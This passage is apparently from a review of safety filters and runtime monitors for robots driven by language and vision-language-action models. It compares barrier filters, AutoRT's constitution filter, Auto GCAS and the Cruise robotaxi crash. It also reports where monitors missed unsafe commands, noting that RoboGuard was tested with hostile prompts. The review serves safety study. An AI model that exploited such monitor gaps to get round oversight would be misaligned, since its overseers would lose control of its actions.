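The full filter had no violations in any of the eight combinations. This shows that the arm can follow the filter's commands closely enough to stay out of the marked regions, which simulation alone could not establish. But the scores count only violations of restrictions that the system itself generated. If GPT-4o had failed to mark the space above the laptop, carrying water there would not have counted as a violation.

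A separate test compared the language model's choices with a list of more than 50 correct restrictions. When the system queried the model about one relationship at a time, it found 99% of them, but only 60% of the restrictions it generated were correct. The rest were unnecessary, and some would block harmless movements. Asking for everything at once lowered the share found to 78% and the share correct to 29%. The researchers had adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their validation data, so results with unfamiliar objects may be worse.

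Those unnecessary restrictions did not noticeably slow the work in a small user study, in which people steered the arm to move bottles. They completed 132 transfers per hour with the filter and 120 without it, and the share of time in violation fell from 5% to zero. Brunke and colleagues also ran the filter with learned controllers in a real kitchen, on five tasks such as putting a metal cup in a microwave. Only the arm and what it carried moved in these scenes, whereas in a hospital corridor the filter would need a map that changes as people walk through.

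### Safety layers around vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action model* is a learned controller that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Success rates alone can hide dangerous behaviour by such models. In a pilot for *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), the model SmolVLA made 40 attempts to put groceries in a box with a small physical robot arm. It succeeded in 26 but behaved unsafely in four of those. The researchers judged safety from video and checked only two of the benchmark's eight kinds of constraint, so they may have missed other breaches.

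*VLSA* (2025) places a barrier filter under a model of this type, and the filter changes the model's commands as little as possible. *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive physical trials of a comparable layer, on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a four-legged Ghost Robotics Vision 60. The trials used three general vision-language models and NaVILA, a vision-language-action model for legged robots, one at a time to propose short moves, such as turning 30 degrees or walking 50 cm forward.

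A lower layer turns each move into a goal on a map of nearby obstacles and samples possible paths over the next 2.5 seconds. It carries out a path's first command only if the clearance around the robot shrinks by no more than 5% in each predicted step of 0.05 seconds, which corresponds to an α of about 1 per second. If no path passes, the robot stops. The table compares this planner with and without the barrier condition, with all results given as percentages of trials.

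| Test | Trials per version | Collisions without → with | Task success without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, fixed obstacle | 20 | 80 → 0 | 35 → 40 |
| Humanoid, obstacle appears suddenly | 20 | 100 → 0 | 55 → 70 |
| Humanoid, simple instructions | 75 in total with the next row | 33 → 0 | 75 → 75 |
| Humanoid, complex instructions | See above | 50 → 0 | 75 → 75 |
| Four-legged robot, simple instructions | Not stated | 67 → 20 | 47 → 73 |
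| Four-legged robot, complex instructions | Not stated | 91 → 8 | 46 → 54 |

A "collision" here means either touching an obstacle or crossing a set boundary around it. Overall success stayed level or rose with the barrier, so it did not reduce collisions simply by stopping the robot. Individual models could still do worse, however. When Claude proposed the moves past the fixed obstacle, the humanoid reached its target in four of five trials without the barrier and in none with it. Five trials are too few to tell whether the barrier caused this. Zero collisions in 75 trials is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 4%.

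A correct filter can still allow collisions when the sensors miss obstacles, as happened with the four-legged robot. Most of its remaining collisions involved thin wires, table edges, narrow poles and objects in blind spots, which its older laser scanner had not recorded on the map. The barrier function h measured clearance on that map, so it stayed positive even as the robot walked into a wire.

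Kulkarni and colleagues also report that the humanoid collided in all 60 trials without the safety layer and in none of the 60 trials with it. They switched off the entire lower layer, including the path planner, in the trials with collisions, so the comparison does not isolate the barrier's effect. It does show that these models' moves are unsafe to execute directly in a cluttered room.

The proof omits position errors, delays and imperfect tracking of commands. It also treats standing still as safe from any safe position, because the model lets the robot's velocity drop to zero at once. A humanoid in mid-stride has to place its foot and absorb its momentum before it can stop.

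*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL, a system that verifies part of the controller before the robot starts. A large model interprets the image and instruction but passes only a short list of bounded numbers to a small neural network, which also receives readings from safety sensors and chooses the action. A verification program finds the sensor readings for which the small network acts safely no matter what numbers the large model sends. A runtime shield checks the remaining cases. The verification is probabilistic, so a small fraction of the cases it certifies may still be unsafe.

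With the shield, FEARL had no violations in three simulated settings. Corsi and colleagues also transferred its indoor controller to a physical Stretch robot without retraining. The safety sensors in the indoor task measure 11 distances across a 180-degree view, each up to 3 m. If the beams are evenly spaced, they are about 47 cm apart at 1.5 m, so a drip stand can fit between them. The 3 m range is enough for the hospital robot to brake for a stationary person, which it has to do at 2.6 m, but not for a person walking toward it, when it needs 4.2 m.

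### Physical tests of monitors above the motors

There is less evidence for monitors that check whole actions. RoboGuard was tested on a wheeled robot with 35 hostile prompts. Obi and colleagues describe SafeGate's physical experiments only in words, without giving the number of trials, violations, false blocks or completed tasks. They report that the hazard templates helped to prevent unsafe commands, that the system requested a new template when it encountered an unfamiliar hazard, and that its invariants provided a "useful runtime shield".

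This matters more for SafeGate than for a system with good simulated results, because its 230-command benchmark didn't test anything past the gate. The physical experiments were meant to test the contract, the plan verifier and the monitor. They suggest that these parts can run together on a robot, but they can't be used to estimate how often the monitor would catch a breach.

### How long each check takes

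*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the decision time for KNOWS, a barrier filter around a vision-language-action model. The measurements used a simulated arm and a workstation with two large graphics processors. The table lists these times beside others and, because a robot keeps moving while its software decides, converts each into the distance a robot covers at 1 m/s.

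| Step | Time | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checks in the simulation by Qin and colleagues | 0.47 microseconds | Less than 0.001 mm |
| Barrier calculation in KNOWS | 11 ms | 1.1 cm |
| Finding objects and their distances in KNOWS | 28 ms | 2.8 cm |
| The whole of KNOWS | 49 ms | 4.9 cm |
| One filter cycle on the physical arm of Brunke and colleagues | 22 ms | 2.2 cm |
| One output interval of the learned controller in *HazardArena*, on a physical arm | 500 ms | 50 cm |
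| RoboGuard's added time per safe household task | 7.6 s | 7.6 m |

Evaluating a rule is by far the fastest step. Sensing takes longer than the barrier calculation, and the whole of KNOWS barely fits into its 50 ms control step. The 22 ms cycle on the physical arm is shorter partly because the map was already finished. These figures also exclude the time the brakes need to respond. Kulkarni and colleagues do not report a measured delay between the appearance of an obstacle and the humanoid's response, although their test with a sudden obstacle was a good opportunity to measure it.

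Park and colleagues say that querying a separate vision-language model is too slow for the control loop, so earlier filters did it only once, at the start of a task. In their simulations with moving obstacles, the average collision rate over four groups of tasks was 76% without a filter, 71% with a filter that located the obstacle only at the start, and 27% with KNOWS, which updated the positions at every step. KNOWS uses signals inside the controller to identify the object the arm is reaching for, which takes 0.8 ms, and treats everything else as an obstacle. It protects only the end of the arm, so an elbow could still hit something.

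Some monitors also need several observations before they can tell a fault from noise. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that stops an arm and locks its joints when enough evidence of danger has accumulated. Without it, the arm left the safe region in 83 of 180 runs with injected faults. In one run, the alarm came at step 154, and the arm would have left the region at step 206. But some faults, such as a force of 25 newtons during a drawer task, pushed the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. A more sensitive threshold would catch more of these faults but also cause more unnecessary stops.

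The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that time spent diagnosing a problem can cause the collision the diagnosis was meant to prevent. It describes one detector that signals unusual behaviour in under 100 ms and can trigger replanning or a return to an earlier state. The hospital could similarly have a language model decide, before the robot sets off, which objects and rooms need protection, and have a monitor check the badge scan just before the cabinet opens. Slowing down for a patient must rely on sensors and a filter that respond within a fraction of a second.

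## Records and accident reports from robots in service

Robots in service run for months or years, so their records include rare events that trials are likely to miss. In a trial, a robot may run for only a few dozen hours, and the researchers choose which faults to introduce. In a report to a California regulator, Cruise (2024), a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, said its cars had driven over five million miles before one of them first injured a pedestrian. At that rate, a 5,000-mile test would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including such an injury.

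Service records usually lack a comparison group. If a hospital's robots hurt nobody in a year with a monitor, they might also have hurt nobody without one. The records also don't include the violations that the monitor missed. If a robot drives too fast past a patient whom its camera has overlooked, the monitor allows the movement and the log shows an empty corridor. Someone will report an injury, but probably not a near miss. Service records are therefore more useful for learning how a monitor can fail than for estimating how often it fails.

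### An office fleet with a written constitution

Google DeepMind ran a fleet of robots under a written "constitution" to collect training data for learned controllers. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks over seven months in four office buildings, with more than 20 working at once at the peak. Each robot had one arm, and most could drive around. One person supervised three to five mobile robots or up to eight stationary ones.

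AutoRT chose the robots' tasks in four steps:

1. The robot drove to a place with objects, and a vision-language model described the scene.
2. A language model read the description and the constitution and proposed tasks.
3. A second prompt, which also contained the constitution, filtered the tasks. It assigned each one to a human operator, a scripted picking program or a learned controller, or rejected it with a reason.
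4. The system picked one accepted task at random, and the robot attempted it.

The constitution began with general rules adapted from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Further rules required the model to avoid tasks involving people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment. Others described the robot's limits, such as its maximum payload and its single arm.

AutoRT checked tasks against its constitution only before the arm moved. If somebody reached for the same cup as the robot after the system had accepted a task, this check could not stop the arm. The supervisor and conventional robot safety controls had to do that.

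In a sample of 259 tasks from 64 scenes, Ahn and colleagues judged 31 unsafe or impossible for the robot. The filter rejected 17 of these, and human operators refused the 14 it let through. Based on the published totals, the filter also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, so most of the tasks it rejected were acceptable.

A harder test used five scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. The table gives the percentage of safe tasks, with and without the constitution at each step.

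| Prompt that proposed the tasks | No filter | Filter without the constitution | Filter with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the constitution | 18 | 15 | 57 |
| With the constitution | 70 | 67 | 83 |

The constitution helped at both steps, while a filter without it did not. Even with the constitution at both steps, five of the 30 tasks that passed were unsafe. Ahn and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot guarantee compliance and that the robots still need human supervision.

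The 77,000 attempts are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The scripted picking program made about 95% of them and succeeded in 21% of its attempts. The learned controller made 936 attempts and succeeded in 4.7%. The evaluation covers the proposed tasks, the variety of the data and the success of the attempts, but gives no count of near misses or emergency stops, so it can't show how often a robot did something dangerous during a task that had passed the filter.

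Google DeepMind has since worked on generating such rules from data. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, start with photographs of homes and offices and have a model add a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table. A language model then writes harmless and harmful instructions for the scene, along with rules against the harmful ones. Other test questions come from hospital reports of injuries. The resulting benchmark, ASIMOV, compares a model's judgement of whether an instruction is undesirable with human judgement.

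With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements matched people's in 84.3% of cases, more than with human-written constitutions or with none. An automatic procedure for amending rules raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. When the model finds a violation, it can also name the rule and suggest a correction, which is the kind of explanation a planner needs after a refusal. But even at the best score, about one judgement in six differed from people's, and that score comes from answers to questions, not from robots in service.

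### An aircraft system that overrides the pilot

The US Air Force has far longer experience with a monitor that takes control. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. It guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or unable to avoid it. The pilot may be disoriented, or may be unconscious from the forces of a turn, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues note in a study of test pilots' trust in the system. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

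The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a profile of the terrain. If the path meets the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how this saved a trainee pilot who had lost consciousness. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the system has to manoeuvre the aircraft automatically, but only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. As in the Simplex architecture, a fixed, well-tested response replaces the usual controller, here the pilot.

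A simplified calculation with assumed figures shows how late the system can act. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s loses 100 m of height per second. Gravity offsets part of the 5 g pull, so the path curves upward with an acceleration of about 4 g, or 40 m/s². The aircraft then follows an arc of radius

r = v² / a = 200² / 40 = 1,000 m

and loses 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 134 m before it is level. If rolling upright takes one second, the system has to start about 234 m above the ground, before any safety margin. If safety depended on a pilot who needs two seconds to respond to a warning, the warning would have to come at 434 m. A pilot who deliberately pulls out of practice dives at 300 m would then receive a false warning every time.

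The designers ranked three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Fighter pilots often have to fly close to the ground, and a monitor that took over the controls each time would make their work impossible. Pilots who expect false activations also have a reason to override real ones.

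The "do no harm" requirement applies to the fallback itself. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) divides it into three conditions. The recovery must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft's structure, it must not lead to uncontrollable flight, and the pilot must be able to intervene. A hospital could set similar conditions for its robot's emergency stop, for example that braking must not tip the robot over or throw a vial from its tray.

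The Air Force Research Laboratory's (AFRL) *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL account gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The totals probably differ because the pages were written at different times. The Air Force was still maintaining the system on F-16s in March 2026, according to AETC's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

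These saves are unusually good evidence from service, even without a comparison group. An unconscious pilot diving toward the ground would almost certainly have crashed without the system. This is less clear if the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a second later. The total also leaves out false activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, but 11 saved aircraft cannot establish that percentage.

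Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a monitor on a hospital robot. The terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. In a hospital, patients move around, and a robot that brakes may block a fire door. The success of Auto GCAS is therefore strong evidence for automatic intervention when the hazard is mapped and one fallback works almost everywhere, but weaker evidence for robots that work among people.

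### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the lane of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi, which had no passengers or safety driver, hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while carrying out a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman (2024) used both reports for an independent safety analysis, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The table combines their timings, measured from the robotaxi's impact.

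| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 m from the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi starts to send steering and braking commands |
| 0 s | It hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A fault check detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and triggers another stop |
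| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, about 6 m farther on |

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes a collision detection program that selected the robotaxi's response to a collision based on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The car was programmed to stay where it stopped after some collisions and to pull over out of traffic after others.

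The program used tracking data recorded just before the impact to estimate where on the car it occurred. The pedestrian was then so close that the car's laser scanners could detect only her raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane. The program therefore classified the frontal collision as a side impact and selected the pull-over manoeuvre instead of an emergency stop. Exponent identifies this as the root cause of the second movement.

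A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre would have allowed it to stay, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software searched for another place to stop. The fallback ran as programmed but used incorrect information about both the impact and the lane.

After a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so its unreliable recognition of the woman did not affect the response. It had no equally cautious default for the location of the impact. If it had treated an uncertain location as frontal, the car would have stayed where it was.

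The conditions Huang and colleagues tested on a simulated lunar robot would have had the same effect. Their executor allows an irreversible action only after confirming every precondition. Having nobody underneath is one precondition for driving off after a car has hit someone. The scanners had blind spots near and under the car, so they could not have confirmed this, and the car would have had to wait for a person to check.

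Cruise's remote staff in Arizona, who could have helped, connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. It had stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from those staff before it moved, because a pedestrian had just been hit and then disappeared from tracking. Requiring that approval is the "escalate" verdict, which works only if the fallback gives somebody time to answer.

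Waiting can also cause problems. Before the accident, the city had complained about Cruise cars obstructing traffic and emergency crews, which is a good reason to have a pull-over manoeuvre. The manoeuvre aims for a stopped state that the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, and that SAE J3016, which defines it, states that safety is outside its scope. Pulling over can be the best response to a flat tyre, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car.

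A fault check unrelated to pedestrians finally stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, one rear wheel turned differently from the others, and the accumulated difference put the car into a degraded state. According to the investigation, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres. Exponent calls the response an immediate stop, while Koopman reads Cruise's definitions as prescribing a gradual one, which fits the three seconds the response took. The check succeeded because it used a different kind of measurement from the program that had made the error. A second check based on the same laser data would probably have repeated the mistake.

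### Whether the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact

Exponent concludes that the first impact may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it, while Koopman stresses that the car could physically have stopped in time. Both positions rely on the same calculation. The car had to request braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid contact completely, and the pedestrian had only just landed in its lane at that point. It first requested braking about half a second later, after travelling about four metres further. An instant response would have been extraordinary for a person, but Koopman notes that the industry promotes its cars partly on superhuman reaction times.

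Koopman also finds earlier opportunities. The software tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan on paths consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's own impact, but it did not consider collisions between other road users. Still earlier, while the pedestrian was crossing the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h because its learned model predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. California law requires drivers who approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed, so he considers this a potential violation.

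A monitor could enforce a rule close to that legal requirement, using a crosswalk on the map, a tracked pedestrian and a measured speed. The car correctly predicted the woman's path and did not hit her as she crossed. Without the later collision and the detailed reports on it, few people outside Cruise would have learned that the car had accelerated toward her. Ordinary service records omit many such events.

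### Defects that stay hidden in service

The recall covered 950 driving systems, all with the defect, and software released between October 2021 and October 2023. Cruise said the triggering case was a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Before filing the recall, it spent about three weeks searching historical driving data and running simulations to find out when the error could recur. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. A fleet can therefore drive millions of miles without testing a fallback in the situation where it causes harm.

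The accident also shows how much the public record depends on the operator. Quinn Emanuel found that by the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging aloud, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it. The investigators blamed poor leadership and judgement, and found no proof of intent to deceive. Cruise accepted the findings. The investigators' clients included both Cruise and GM, as Smith (2024) notes. They did not interview the regulators, and the published version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted.

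NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also investigated whether Cruise cars took enough care around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Such encroachments are missed violations that somebody happened to see, so the number on record depends on who was watching and whether they reported what they saw.

Stopping too readily can also be dangerous. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into hard braking by Cruise cars, which led to a second recall in 2024. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warns that unexpected braking increases the risk that a vehicle following closely will hit the car from behind. Braking when nothing in the road justifies it is a false block that can cause a collision. The same could happen in the hospital if a robot brakes for a shadow while a nurse pushing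 a bed walks close behind it.

### What safety standards require

Manufacturers of industrial robots have to show that functions such as protective stops and speed limits work reliably. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades these functions by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. At performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, that probability must be below one in a million. The standard also sets requirements for how the system handles faults and how engineers develop and test its software.

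A language-model check could hardly meet this level by itself. AutoRT's filter missed 14 of 31 unsuitable tasks, and newer models would have to improve on that by many orders of magnitude. Testing alone could not establish the required reliability in a reasonable time. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a manufacturer would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 20 robots working eight hours a day would take about 51 years to reach that total, and the earlier results might no longer apply if the model changed.

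A low failure rate would not solve the problem in the Cruise accident either. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to it. The components worked, but the system, as designed, could not correctly interpret a person lying against the front of the car. Koopman calls for engineers to analyse such *functional insufficiencies* in addition to faults. For the hospital robot, this means testing the emergency stop and every other fallback with a blocked camera, a wrong map and a person on the floor, as well as with a broken wire.
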